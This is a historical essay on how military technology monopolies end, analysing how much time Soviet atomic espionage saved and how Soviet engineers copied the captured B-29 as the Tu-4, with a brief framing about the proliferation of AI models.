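# How military technology monopolies were lost through spying, capture, migration, sale and reinvention, and what this suggests for AI

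## What a military monopoly is and the five ways one is lost

A military monopoly is a period in which one state alone can build and field a given military technology. The best-known example is the American monopoly of the atomic bomb. Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates it from the Trinity test of 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Such monopolies rarely last. Rivals have acquired the technology in five ways: stealing plans, copying captured machines, taking in the experts who built them, buying the technology or receiving it as a gift, and working it out for themselves. A government that wants to keep its monopoly needs to know how much each route matters so it can decide whether to put its effort into catching spies, controlling exports, keeping its engineers at home or moving faster.

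Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question again, because governments expect the most capable systems to bring military advantage and a few companies hold them. A rival could steal a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. It could also train its own model on the original model's answers (distillation), hire the company's researchers, or rediscover the methods.

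### Monopoly, lead and channel

The lead is the time between the leader's first working version and a rival's. The American lead in atomic bombs was a little more than four years over the Soviet Union and more than seven over Britain, which tested its first bomb in October 1952. A leader has a separate lead over each rival, and its monopoly ends when the shortest lead does.

Both quantities depend on what counts as having the weapon. Gordin found that Americans who forecast a Soviet bomb in the late 1940s were mostly vague about whether they meant knowledge of how to make one, a working reactor, a first test, a sizable stockpile or a bomb that could reach the United States, so the same "five years" could mean quite different things. Historians generally use the first successful test because it has a date. But a country that has tested a weapon may not yet be able to field it, so a monopoly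 in the strict sense can last months or years after the test.

A channel is a route by which a rival gains the technology. There are five:

- Espionage: Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945.
- Capture: Soviet engineers took apart an American B-29 bomber that had made an emergency landing in the Soviet Far East, and built a copy.
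- Migration of experts: Wernher von Braun and other designers of the German V-2 rocket went to work for the United States Army after Germany's defeat.
- Sale or gift: Britain sold the Soviet Union the Rolls-Royce jet engines from which Soviet engineers developed the engine of the MiG-15 fighter.
- Independent invention: Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each developed a jet engine in the 1930s without help from the other.

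Real programmes combine these routes. A CIA study of the agency's failure to foresee the Soviet test lists sources of help that the agency's timeline had left out, including published information, espionage and captured or "immigrant" German scientists.

### What each channel can carry

Spies mostly deliver documents, which carry explicit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people can write down and copy, such as drawings, formulas or computer code. Published papers carry it too. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by practice and that documents do not fully convey. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, give the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain, and which nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions. In weapons work, the missing knowledge may look trivial once someone has found it. Carrigan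 (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, reports that Iranian engineers lost some centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, before they discovered that traces of sweat from the assemblers' bare hands were unbalancing them.

A captured machine shows its recipients which of many possible arrangements of parts works. They can then reverse-engineer it, which means working out how to make the product by taking apart or testing an example. They can learn less from it about production. An engineer can measure a turbine blade and analyse its alloy, but cannot tell from a single blade how the maker cast it, how much variation in its dimensions the engine would tolerate, or how many blades they scrapped.

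People carry tacit knowledge as well as the explicit knowledge they remember. According to Dennis in *The Less Apparent Component*, physicists in the 1930s who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often could not build one from the published papers and needed a student of its inventor, E. O. Lawrence. But each expert has only part of the knowledge needed. Dennis points out that the machinists who shaped the metal for American bombs and the workers who assembled them had tacit knowledge distinct from the designers', so a state that hires a famous designer may still lack the skills to make and assemble the parts.

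A sale or gift can transfer drawings, a working example, instructors, parts and materials all at once. In the nuclear field, the most serious form is sensitive nuclear assistance, which means help with weapon design, weapon-grade material or the plants that make it. A purchase can also include skill that has been built into a machine. Dennis describes a method for copying DNA that once depended on one technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory and later became a machine any laboratory could buy. But the supplier decides what to leave out, and the buyer may still depend on the supplier for spare parts and advice.

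News of a success shows only that the thing is possible, but even that is useful to a rival. Before the Trinity test nobody could be certain that a plutonium bomb would explode, and a government that spent heavily on one risked getting nothing. The CIA study calls the Soviet certainty on this point an "incalculable advantage". Some scientists argued in the late 1940s that the bomb's only secret had been that it could be built, which Hiroshima gave away. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) observes that their argument assumes secrecy was meant to preserve a permanent monopoly. The better-informed generals, such as Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime American bomb programme (the Manhattan Project), would have said it was meant to make the bomb more expensive for a rival and to gain time. On that view, a secret that leaked after five years would still have been useful until then.

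### Absorptive capacity and bottlenecks

A recipient gains from a channel only if it can use what comes through. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Firms that do their own research are better at using other people's, and a firm that neglects a field early may be unable to enter it later. For a state that wants a weapon, the term as used here also covers the people, industry and materials needed to use what it obtains.

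In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, who wrote a standard history of the Soviet bomb, says that the Soviet Union had built up a strong physics community in the 1920s and 1930s. These physicists could use the intelligence from the American project, and Holloway thinks they could also have gone on without it, more slowly. This makes it hard to judge what the intelligence was worth. The states best able to use a stolen design are also the ones that would soonest have managed without it. A state with few physicists and no chemical industry has the most to learn from the design, but may be unable to build the weapon even with it.

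A laggard's absorptive capacity may also affect whether the leader shares technology at all. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model two countries that divide their resources between arms and production. In their model, the leader has an incentive to block a transfer of technology with both civilian and military uses when the initial gap is large, the security of output is low and the laggard can absorb relatively little. This result is theoretical, and it concerns transfers that the leader controls, not theft.

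A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step in a programme, the one that sets its finishing date. Suppose that a bomb needs a design, which will take three years, and a stock of plutonium, which will take five, and that the two efforts run side by side. The programme then takes

max(3, 5) = 5 years.

Suppose a rival needs three years to design a bomb and five to make the plutonium, and does both at once, so the programme takes five years. A spy who delivers a complete design cuts the design work to one year but saves the programme no time, because the plutonium still takes five. Reactor blueprints that cut the plutonium work to two years shorten the programme by only two years, because the design still takes three. With both, the programme takes two years, which is three years less than with neither. The stolen design therefore saves a year only if the rival also has the blueprints. When a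 rival uses several channels together, there may be no single answer to how much each contributed.

Real programmes have many more steps than this, and some must wait for others, but the point still holds. Gordin argues that a shortage of uranium, run-down heavy industry and competing civilian needs did most to slow the Soviet bomb builders, who had started on the physics in the middle of the war.

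### Time saved

Time saved is the difference between when a rival would have succeeded without a channel's help and when it did succeed with it:

time saved = T(without the channel) − T(with the channel)

T(with) can be established once the archives open, but T(without) can never be observed because the state did use the channel. T(without) is also a range of possible dates, and a channel may help mainly by ruling out the longest delays while barely changing the most likely date. The difference can even be negative, if stolen material leads scientists to pursue an unworkable design. Holloway recounts in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet physicists worked until early 1954 on a hydrogen-bomb concept that matched an early American one and never yielded a practicable weapon, though this doesn't settle whether American secrets delayed them overall.

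Historians estimate T(without) from indirect evidence. Some recipients develop their own design alongside the copy, and its date can be used as an estimate. Physics Today (1996) dates the test of the first "native" Soviet atomic bomb to 24 September 1951, about two years and a month after the test of the copied one, which suggests that espionage saved roughly two years. That figure could be too low or too high. By 1951 the designers of the native bomb had the benefit of a working plutonium industry and a successful test, so without espionage they might have needed longer. But they also presumably had to share staff and plutonium with the copy, so they might have finished sooner if there had been no copy.

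Some participants described how much the help was worth to them. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet weapons laboratory, said that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on the first Soviet reactor. He was repeating the judgement of Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, as Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview. The reactor was experimental, so the uranium saved a year on the bomb only if that reactor was the bottleneck. Kurchatov was enthusiastic about the espionage but didn't estimate how much time it saved. In a letter that the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes, he wrote that it had let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". Wellerstein doubts that anyone can easily quantify such savings, since Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the stolen information and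 redid the work themselves.

Witnesses also have reputations to protect. In 1996 Holloway described a "bitter dispute" in Russia over whether scientists or the intelligence services deserved credit for the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov wrote *The Khariton version* to refute the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, was responsible for it. The dispute gives physicists a reason to make low estimates of the time spying saved, and retired intelligence officers a reason to make high ones.

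Another approach is to compare the recipient with countries that lacked the channel. This works best with many otherwise similar countries, but there are few in the history of weapons. Gordin notes that in 1945 there were only two cases: the Americans, who had built a bomb in three and a half years, and the Germans, who had failed. There are more cases now, but countries with and without help also differ in wealth, industry, access to uranium and determination. Suppliers may also prefer to help programmes that already look promising, which would make the help seem more effective than it was.

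American forecasts of the date of a Soviet bomb made no explicit allowance for espionage, but they are poor estimates of T(without) because the forecasters had other reasons to be wrong. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the probable date, nearly four years later than the actual one. Gordin gives most weight to Stalin, whom Groves and others had left out of their reckoning, and who forced a ruined economy to serve the project at the expense of an impoverished population. Attributing the whole gap to Fuchs and other spies would therefore credit them with time saved by Stalin's mobilisation.

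### The missing failures

In most of the famous cases, the rival caught up. Thefts that led nowhere leave few records, and imported plants that never worked are seldom written about, so any rule drawn from the famous cases needs checking against the failures.

Carrigan's own finding shows why. States that built nuclear weapons, or made significant progress towards them, relied almost entirely on their own scientists. Although many sent part of the first generation abroad for training, they almost never recruited foreigners. We can't tell from successes alone whether this approach helped these states succeed or whether every state with nuclear ambitions used it, including those that got nowhere. In the second case, it wouldn't explain their success.

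Including the failures may well change the conclusions. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that weapons have become so complex that imitating them no longer saves time or money, contrary to what many scholars of international relations have assumed. Their argument concerns modern systems such as jet fighters, but even with a design as old as the fission bomb, a country can receive help and succeed without the help having made much difference. Dennis cites news reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, and judges that the gift did very little to speed up the Pakistani programme. In a simple tally of channels and outcomes, the case would still count as a gift followed by a bomb.

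## How spies helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb

Soviet agents passed information from the British and American bomb projects to Moscow from 1941 onwards. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, described the American design that the Soviet Union followed for the bomb it tested on 29 August 1949. By most published estimates, this saved between one and two years. The spies could help much less with finding uranium and building plants to process it, which took most of the Soviet effort.

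An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is a rare form of uranium that has to be separated from the common form, a process called enrichment. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so reactors have to make it from uranium. The Soviet project, like the American one, pursued both materials.

### The first reports, 1941 to 1943

Soviet physicists were already working on the problem when the first intelligence arrived. Holloway, in the interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes a paper in which Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. They never published it, because Germany invaded in June 1941. They had started from an article that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had published openly. Peierls and a colleague, Otto Frisch, used the same article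 for a secret memorandum to the British government, which set up a committee of physicists, known as MAUD, to examine the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was possible with 25 pounds of enriched uranium, or about 11 kilograms, which was close to the Soviet figure.

John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents later known as the Cambridge Five, passed on the MAUD report, which reached Moscow in October 1941. Soviet leaders did nothing with it, because the German army was advancing on the capital and a weapon that would take years to build could not stop the attack. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and its foreign intelligence, also suspected a trap because the material from the British agents seemed too good.

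Högselius and Klüppelberg argue in *Bomb geographies* that the secret reports gave the Kremlin its interest in nuclear scientists, since it had previously assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. That may well be so, but the effect took almost a year to appear. Stalin ordered uranium research to resume only on 28 September 1942, after he received separate information about German work, and the programme that followed was small.

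Igor Kurchatov, who would lead the Soviet bomb project, first saw the intelligence in October or November 1942. He concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought, and that very good physicists had written the British report. His colleagues had reached a similar estimate of how much material a bomb needed, so the report was probably valuable to him because it covered how to make a bomb more fully than Soviet work had, and because it was evidence that another government took the idea seriously. In mid-1943 he assessed another 237 documents, on plutonium and enriched uranium, and rated them highly.

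*Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) says that the intelligence helped Kurchatov choose the direction of research. It did not let him narrow the work much at first, and his plan for 1943 covered three kinds of reactor and more than one method of enrichment. He had very little to carry it out with. The paper lists his starting resources as one gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, six tons of steel, two lathes and 30,000 roubles, along with some other metals and some space. A progress report to the government, *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943), records that an enrichment installation due by 1 January existed only as a draft in February.

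### What each agent supplied

Fuchs was the most important source, because he knew about both the bomb material and the weapon itself. Born in Germany, he came to the United States with the British scientific mission. In New York in 1944 he worked on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he was one of three British scientists with complete access to that work.

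He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and stayed until June 1946. From there he supplied measurements of plutonium that were new to Soviet scientists, who had no samples to analyse. They learned, for instance, that plutonium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, which complicates the design of a bomb. He also described implosion, the design that solved this problem by using ordinary explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides.

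The other spies at Los Alamos could not match Fuchs because they had less access to information, according to Alan Carr, a historian at the laboratory (*Oscar Seborer*, 2020). The laboratory told technicians only what they needed for their own tasks, while Fuchs belonged to the scientific staff and attended meetings that cut across divisions.

The physicist Theodore Hall was 19 when he decided to give secrets to the Soviet Union. His contribution is hard to separate from the other spies'. Wellerstein credits "Fuchs and the others" with giving the Soviets a reasonably complete understanding of how implosion was meant to work.

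David Greenglass was an army machinist at Los Alamos who worked on the moulds for the explosive charges. He handed over sketches and written descriptions of them, and a diagram of the whole bomb. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked him below Fuchs, partly because he could not supply a mathematical formula concerning the charges when a Soviet official asked for it. It also noted that the courier Harry Gold proposed a second visit to Greenglass, but Gold's Soviet superior thought it was not worth the trouble. Greenglass may still have known practical details about the moulds that a theorist like Fuchs did not.

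George Koval was a Soviet spy in the production plants. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family and returned to the United States in 1940 as a trained Soviet military intelligence officer. The US Army drafted him and, by luck, sent him to the Oak Ridge plants in Tennessee and then to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. His job monitoring radiation let him move around freely. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* recounts that he reported on the production of polonium, a rare element used in the bomb's initiator, which starts the nuclear reaction. In 2007 the Russian Defence Ministry's newspaper said that the initiator of the first Soviet bomb had followed his "recipe", but it was reporting a posthumous medal for Koval and may have overstated his role. Holloway told the magazine only that Koval's reports had helped the Soviets connect the polonium from Oak Ridge with the bomb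 work at Los Alamos.

Historians first learned of the Los Alamos spy Oscar Seborer from *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019). He was an army technician with some university training in electrical engineering, and his group developed the circuit that fired the bomb's detonators simultaneously. The *New York Times* reported in January 2020 that his knowledge had probably surpassed that of the other Los Alamos spies and had played a crucial role. Carr disagrees and rates his information as roughly equal in value to Greenglass's. No document shows what Seborer passed on, and he would have known nothing about producing plutonium and little about the physics of the weapon.

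### How Soviet scientists checked the material

Beria suspected a trap, so Soviet physicists had to check whether the stolen figures were correct. Kurchatov could not tell most of them where his information came from. He shared some of it with Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, but many of the others believed that a second Soviet group was working on the same problems. They did their calculations without knowing that an American answer existed, and Kurchatov could compare their results with the stolen figures.

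The physicist Roald Sagdeev passed on a story that Kurchatov once looked over a theorist's new formulas, silently took the American papers out of his safe, compared the two and told the man to try again. The story may have been embellished, but it fits what Holloway heard, that Kurchatov had a great reputation for scientific intuition and often owed it to intelligence from spies.

Soviet scientists could also test some of the information by experiment. In September 1944 they started up a cyclotron in Moscow that made traces of plutonium, and Kurchatov's brother Boris began to study the metal's properties. The agents' reports also provided a check on one another, because a planted falsehood was less likely where they agreed. Soviet intelligence kept its main sources from knowing about each other, and although Gold carried material for both Fuchs and Greenglass, Hall used a different courier.

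Checking took time, so a stolen result saved Soviet physicists less work than the Americans had done to get it. Kovalchuk and colleagues go further and say that the intelligence would have been useless without this additional calculation and proof. That is probably too strong, since a correct answer is easier to confirm than to find.

### Uranium, reactors and plants

By the autumn of 1944 Kurchatov had far more information than he had the means to use. On 29 September he wrote to Beria to ask for more support. In the letter (Kurchatov 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*), he contrasted the enormous effort abroad with a Soviet situation that "remains completely unsatisfactory". In the fuller text that Kovalchuk and colleagues reproduce, he wrote that he had just spent a month on some 3,000 pages of new material, and that raw materials and enrichment were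 in the worst state.

Spies could do little about the Soviet Union's severe shortage of uranium. In July 1943 Kurchatov asked for a stock of 100 tons by the end of 1945, but in April 1944 the government ordered industry to produce just half a ton of uranium metal that year. In August 1945 the Soviet Union still did not know where it would get the uranium for a full programme. Spies reported that the Americans were removing uranium from Germany, but the Soviet Union had to find its own ore. In 1946 it found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in its occupation zone in Germany, and most of the uranium for the early project came from Eastern Europe.

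Holloway cites official figures for 1951 that put more than 600,000 people in the project. About half of them were looking for uranium or mining it, with about 200,000 mining in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and over 100,000 prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the production plants. The project had been tiny before Hiroshima. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

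To turn uranium ore into plutonium, the Soviet Union had to build industries it did not have. It needed very pure graphite and uranium metal for the reactors, and a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, says that "hundreds and hundreds" of institutes, design bureaus and factories took part. German specialists helped with the uranium metal, and one of them, Nikolaus Riehl, was the only German named a Hero of Socialist Labour after the 1949 test. Kurchatov started an experimental reactor in December 1946. The first production reactor followed in mid-1948, and plutonium metal came only in mid-1949, according to the encyclopaedia article *Soviet atomic bomb project*.

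Spies provided some help with the production of fissile material. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, knew about some of the problems the Americans had overcome in building their plutonium reactors, and gave a Soviet officer small samples of uranium. Fuchs sent extensive data on enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion. Yet the Soviet Union got no highly enriched uranium until 1951, two years after it tested a copy of the bomb that Fuchs had also described. Engineers could build one bomb from a detailed description and some plutonium, but a description of gaseous diffusion did not give them equipment that would run reliably on an industrial scale. Wellerstein judges that the Soviets had to work out most of the production processes themselves, and that making the fissile material is most of the work of making a bomb.

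### The decision to copy, and the test

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to run the project, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. The designers then had to choose between the American design and one of their own. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, they made an exact copy of the American bomb because Beria insisted. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. Both accounts may be true, since much of the pressure came from Beria. Holloway doubts that the copy was exact, because reproducing every detail would have cost more.

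Beria distrusted his scientists, and they expected to suffer if the test failed. The American design had a great advantage for them because it had already worked. A story went round among them that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in advance, with execution for some and long prison terms for others. Nobody has found such a list, and Holloway does not think it existed.

Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss that date, and the bomb was later delayed again. It was exploded on 29 August 1949 at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, with a force equal to 22,000 tons of TNT. Shortly afterwards, Beria asked Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had attended the 1946 American tests in the Pacific, whether this explosion had looked the same.

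### When a stolen design saves time

Plutonium metal became available only a couple of months before the test, so plutonium was probably the bottleneck for the copied bomb. That limits how much time the stolen design could have saved. The following illustration uses round numbers chosen to resemble the Soviet case.

Count the years from August 1945. Suppose that designers with the stolen description have a bomb design ready after 2 years, that designers without it need *D* years, and that enough plutonium is ready after *P* years. The two efforts run in parallel, so:

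time saved by the stolen design = max(*D*, *P*) − max(2, *P*)

| Time needed for an unaided design (*D*) | Time saved if plutonium is ready after 2 years | Time saved if plutonium is ready after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 1.5 years | none |
| 5 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 6 years | 4 years | 2 years |

The middle column roughly represents Kurchatov's original schedule, with a bomb in 1947, and the right-hand column shows what happened. In every row, the two-year delay in getting plutonium reduces the time saved by the stolen design by between one and a half and two years. If Soviet physicists could have designed a working bomb by themselves within four years, the stolen design spared them work but did not get them a bomb any sooner.

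The example leaves out any help that spies gave with plutonium production, such as May's information about reactors. Such help could have added to the saving.

### The Soviet scientists' own design

The best evidence for *D* is the bomb that Soviet scientists designed themselves and tested in September 1951. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, it weighed half as much as the Nagasaki bomb and exploded with twice the force, equal to about 40,000 tons of TNT. The test shows that Khariton's laboratory could do much more than copy someone else's design. If an unaided first bomb would have been tested on the same date, *D* is about six years, which matches the bottom row of the table.

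Six years may be too long an estimate. A first bomb did not need to be light or unusually powerful, so a team working without the American design might have accepted something cruder and tested it sooner. But the designers of the 1951 bomb had known for six years how the American one worked, so their progress by then is weak evidence of how quickly they would have arrived at implosion on their own.

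Soviet physicists could also have built a bomb without implosion. Enriched uranium can be used in a much simpler design, the gun type, which fires one piece of uranium into another. The Americans were confident enough in this design to use it on Hiroshima without a test. Holloway says that if the Soviet Union had had enriched uranium earlier, its first bomb would have been a gun-type one. It had some in 1951, so even if its physicists had never mastered implosion, they might have had a uranium bomb that year or not long after, depending on how quickly the plant could produce enough. That is roughly the same date as the 1951 test, although Fuchs's data on gaseous diffusion may have helped with the enrichment too.

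### Estimates of the time saved

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in April 1951 that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by "18 months as a minimum". Its staff estimated that the American programme would have been at least 18 months further on by 1951 if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned by the end of 1945. The Americans had built three enrichment plants, each using a different process, and after the war relied almost entirely on one, gaseous diffusion. A country that knew this in advance could avoid building the other two kinds of plant.

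This reasoning applies poorly to the Soviet Union. The Americans had uranium from the Belgian Congo and plenty of industry, so better information might well have helped them move faster. The Soviet Union lacked uranium, and by Holloway's account it followed every path anyway. The committee's list of spies is also doubtful. It included Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada. He fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950, a year after the test, and the committee admitted that he might have passed on nothing before then. The list also left out Hall, Koval and Seborer.

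In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that spying saved the Soviet Union "about two years, according to some estimates", but did not say whose estimates they were. Kovalchuk and colleagues put the saving at approximately a year and show no calculation. They work at the Kurchatov Institute, which grew out of Kurchatov's wartime laboratory and has reasons to emphasise the physicists' role. Holloway gives no figure in the interview.

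The participants mostly argued about credit and gave no dates. *Soviet scientists speak out* describes a lecture in which Khariton and Smirnov supported the physicists' side by pointing to Soviet nuclear research before 1941. They also wrote that the Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs, and Khariton suggested giving him a medal, as Carr notes. These positions are consistent, because physicists can owe a great deal to a stolen design and still have been capable of doing without it. The later Russian claims for Koval concern only one component, the initiator, and also include no date. Even if the initiator did follow his recipe, he saved the programme time only if an initiator developed without his help would have been ready after everything else.

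The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The congressional staff considered the whole atomic programme, including the ability to produce weapons in quantity, while a comparison of the 1949 and 1951 tests covers only the design. It also matters whether an estimate includes the effect of the early reports. Without them, Stalin might not have started a project in 1942, and Kurchatov would have had no team in place when Hiroshima made the bomb urgent. But Hiroshima would have happened anyway, and the wartime project had not even secured a source of uranium. A later start would have delayed the bomb, though probably by much less than three years.

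A reasonable estimate from this evidence is that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Two years is somewhat better supported, because the 1951 bomb and the first enriched uranium are both evidence for it. The saving could still have been less than a year if Soviet designers could have built a crude implosion bomb on their own by 1950.

### American forecasts

Smithsonian Magazine reports that in October 1946 American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb "some time between 1950 and 1953". Over the following months the estimate moved towards 1953, so the Soviet test came as a shock, even though it was two years behind Moscow's own schedule.

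If spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, it would otherwise have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 instead of in August 1949. Those dates are within the range analysts gave in 1946, so the analysts might have been right about a Soviet Union without spies, though perhaps for the wrong reasons. The CIA's 1948 forecast of mid-1953 is harder to excuse, since espionage explains at most about half of the error.

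Mistaken beliefs about uranium probably explain some of the rest. General Groves thought uranium was scarce and tried to secure as much as he could. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium, another possible source of bomb material. But few people had looked for uranium before 1945. Once governments wanted it, Holloway says, prospectors found it in many kinds of rock, and the Soviet Union eventually had as much as it needed.

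## How the Soviet Union copied the captured B-29 and Sidewinder

Soviet aircraft and missile designers twice had complete American weapons to work from, whereas Fuchs could give Soviet physicists only descriptions of the American bomb. Three B-29 heavy bombers landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and Sidewinder air-to-air missiles arrived by way of China in 1958. Soviet factories were producing a copy of each within two years of starting work, though both copies contained important Soviet-designed parts.

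### How the bombers reached Moscow

The B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. Its crew sat in pressurised compartments and aimed its guns by remote control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) puts the cost of the American programme at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project.

The Soviet Union first tried to get the B-29 through Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied America's allies with war materials. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, Stalin asked three times and Washington always refused, although it was generous with fighters, transports and medium bombers. In 1943 Soviet officials slipped the B-29 into a long list of other aircraft, which amused the Americans but did not persuade them. Another request, for 120 B-29s, got no answer.

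On 29 July 1944, a B-29 returning from a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok with electrical trouble. Two more landed there that November and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it could legally keep aircraft that landed there after bombing Japanese targets. It let the crews leave through Iran. Washington wanted good relations with Moscow and made no concerted effort to get the bombers back.

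When the B-29s arrived, the Soviet air force had as many as 15,000 aircraft but, by one estimate, only 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated and unreliable type. Soviet engineers still had experience with large aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports in *Tu-4 BULL* that the Soviet Union had the world's largest force of four-engined bombers in 1940. It had let that force run down because the war against Germany required fighters and ground-attack aircraft.

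On 22 June 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy of the B-29 and gave the designers two years. The copy was later named the Tu-4. He put Andrei Tupolev in charge and cancelled Samolet 64, the long-range bomber that Tupolev was already designing. Tupolev thought copying the B-29 was foolhardy and expected his own aircraft to fly further with more bombs. But Samolet 64 was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment, which the B-29 had.

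### Taking the B-29 apart

Tupolev used each of the three intact bombers for a different purpose. His engineers dismantled the *General H. H. Arnold Special* and kept *Ding Hao!* on the ground as a reference for how the parts fitted together. Pilots flew *Ramp Tramp* to measure its performance and train the crews who would test the copy.

The engineers took the first bomber apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order. They numbered each part, recorded its position, then measured, photographed and weighed it. They also analysed its material, which was especially difficult for plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants. Draughtsmen then drew the part for the factory that would make it, and Tupolev's bureau compared the factory's version with the Boeing original. The bomber had about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draughtsmen made some 40,000 detailed drawings.

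More than 900 factories and institutes took part, and keeping them on schedule may have been harder than making the drawings. Tupolev arranged for each ministry to appoint a senior official who would answer to Beria for late or poor work. A coordinator filled out four cards for every part on order, one each for Tupolev, the aviation ministry, the cooperating ministry and the factory. According to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, people worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

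Stalin had a practical reason for wanting an exact copy, because improving one part of an aircraft can force changes to others. A heavier pump, for example, may need a stronger bracket, and the extra weight may then require changes elsewhere. Fear of Beria's police also encouraged exact copying, and the team even reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage. Leonid Kerber, a radio specialist who worked beside Tupolev, explained in 1991 that they copied such details so that nobody could accuse them of ignoring Stalin's instructions.

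### Where an exact copy was impossible

Much of the B-29's aluminium skin was one-sixteenth of an inch thick. In metric units that is:

25.4 mm ÷ 16 = 1.5875 mm

Soviet plants could not make sheet to that thickness, so Tupolev used sheets between 0.8 and 1.8 mm thick, depending on where they went. The choice mattered because a flat panel's weight rises in proportion to its thickness, while its resistance to bending rises with the cube of its thickness. A skin of 1.8 mm throughout would have been 13 per cent heavier than Boeing's and about 46 per cent stiffer. One of 1.5 mm would have been 5.5 per cent lighter but 16 per cent less stiff.

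Suppose that the engineers had only those two thicknesses and wanted to match the weight of the original skin. If *x* is the share of the skin that gets the thicker sheet, then:

1.8*x* + 1.5(1 − *x*) = 1.5875, so *x* ≈ 0.29

Soviet engineers could use thick sheet on 29 per cent of the skin and would need thin sheet everywhere else. The real aircraft had more thicknesses and many more constraints, so they had to work out how much strength each part needed. The finished Tu-4 weighed only about one per cent more than the B-29. Its designers therefore had to redo some of Boeing's structural analysis, which required knowing how to design a large aircraft.

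The engines were Soviet too. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years, and the designer Arkadiy Shvetsov had developed his own from them. His ASh-73TK produced 2,300 horsepower, slightly more than the B-29's Wright engine, and like the American engine it overheated in early service. Without the earlier licences, Tupolev would have had to copy a troublesome engine as well as an airframe.

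The Tu-4 also carried Soviet 23-millimetre cannon in place of American machine guns. Soviet industry could not make the oversized tyres the aircraft needed, so the Soviet Union sent agents to buy them from war-surplus dealers in the West. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, by a curator at Canada's national science museums, records a Soviet attempt in 1946 to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes.

The remote-controlled guns were the Soviets' greatest success in copying the B-29. On the American bomber, a gunner in a transparent dome aimed a sight, and an analogue computer pointed turrets elsewhere on the aircraft at the target. The engineer Ivan Toropov copied the system, which surprised even Tupolev. Many Western observers had thought such a system was beyond Soviet industry.

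### How much time the copy saved

The first Tu-4 left the factory at Kazan on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May, just under 23 months after Stalin's order. Three appeared at an air show near Moscow that August. Western observers took them for the three missing B-29s until a fourth aircraft, a passenger version, flew past. A German newspaper had reported the copying in November 1946, but most aviation experts dismissed the story because they thought Soviet industry was too backward.

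The Soviet copy became properly operational in 1948 and 1949. American B-29s had entered combat in June 1944, so the United States led in usable bombers of this kind by between four and five years. Soviet factories eventually built about 850 of the copies (845, according to an archival figure in Smithsonian magazine).

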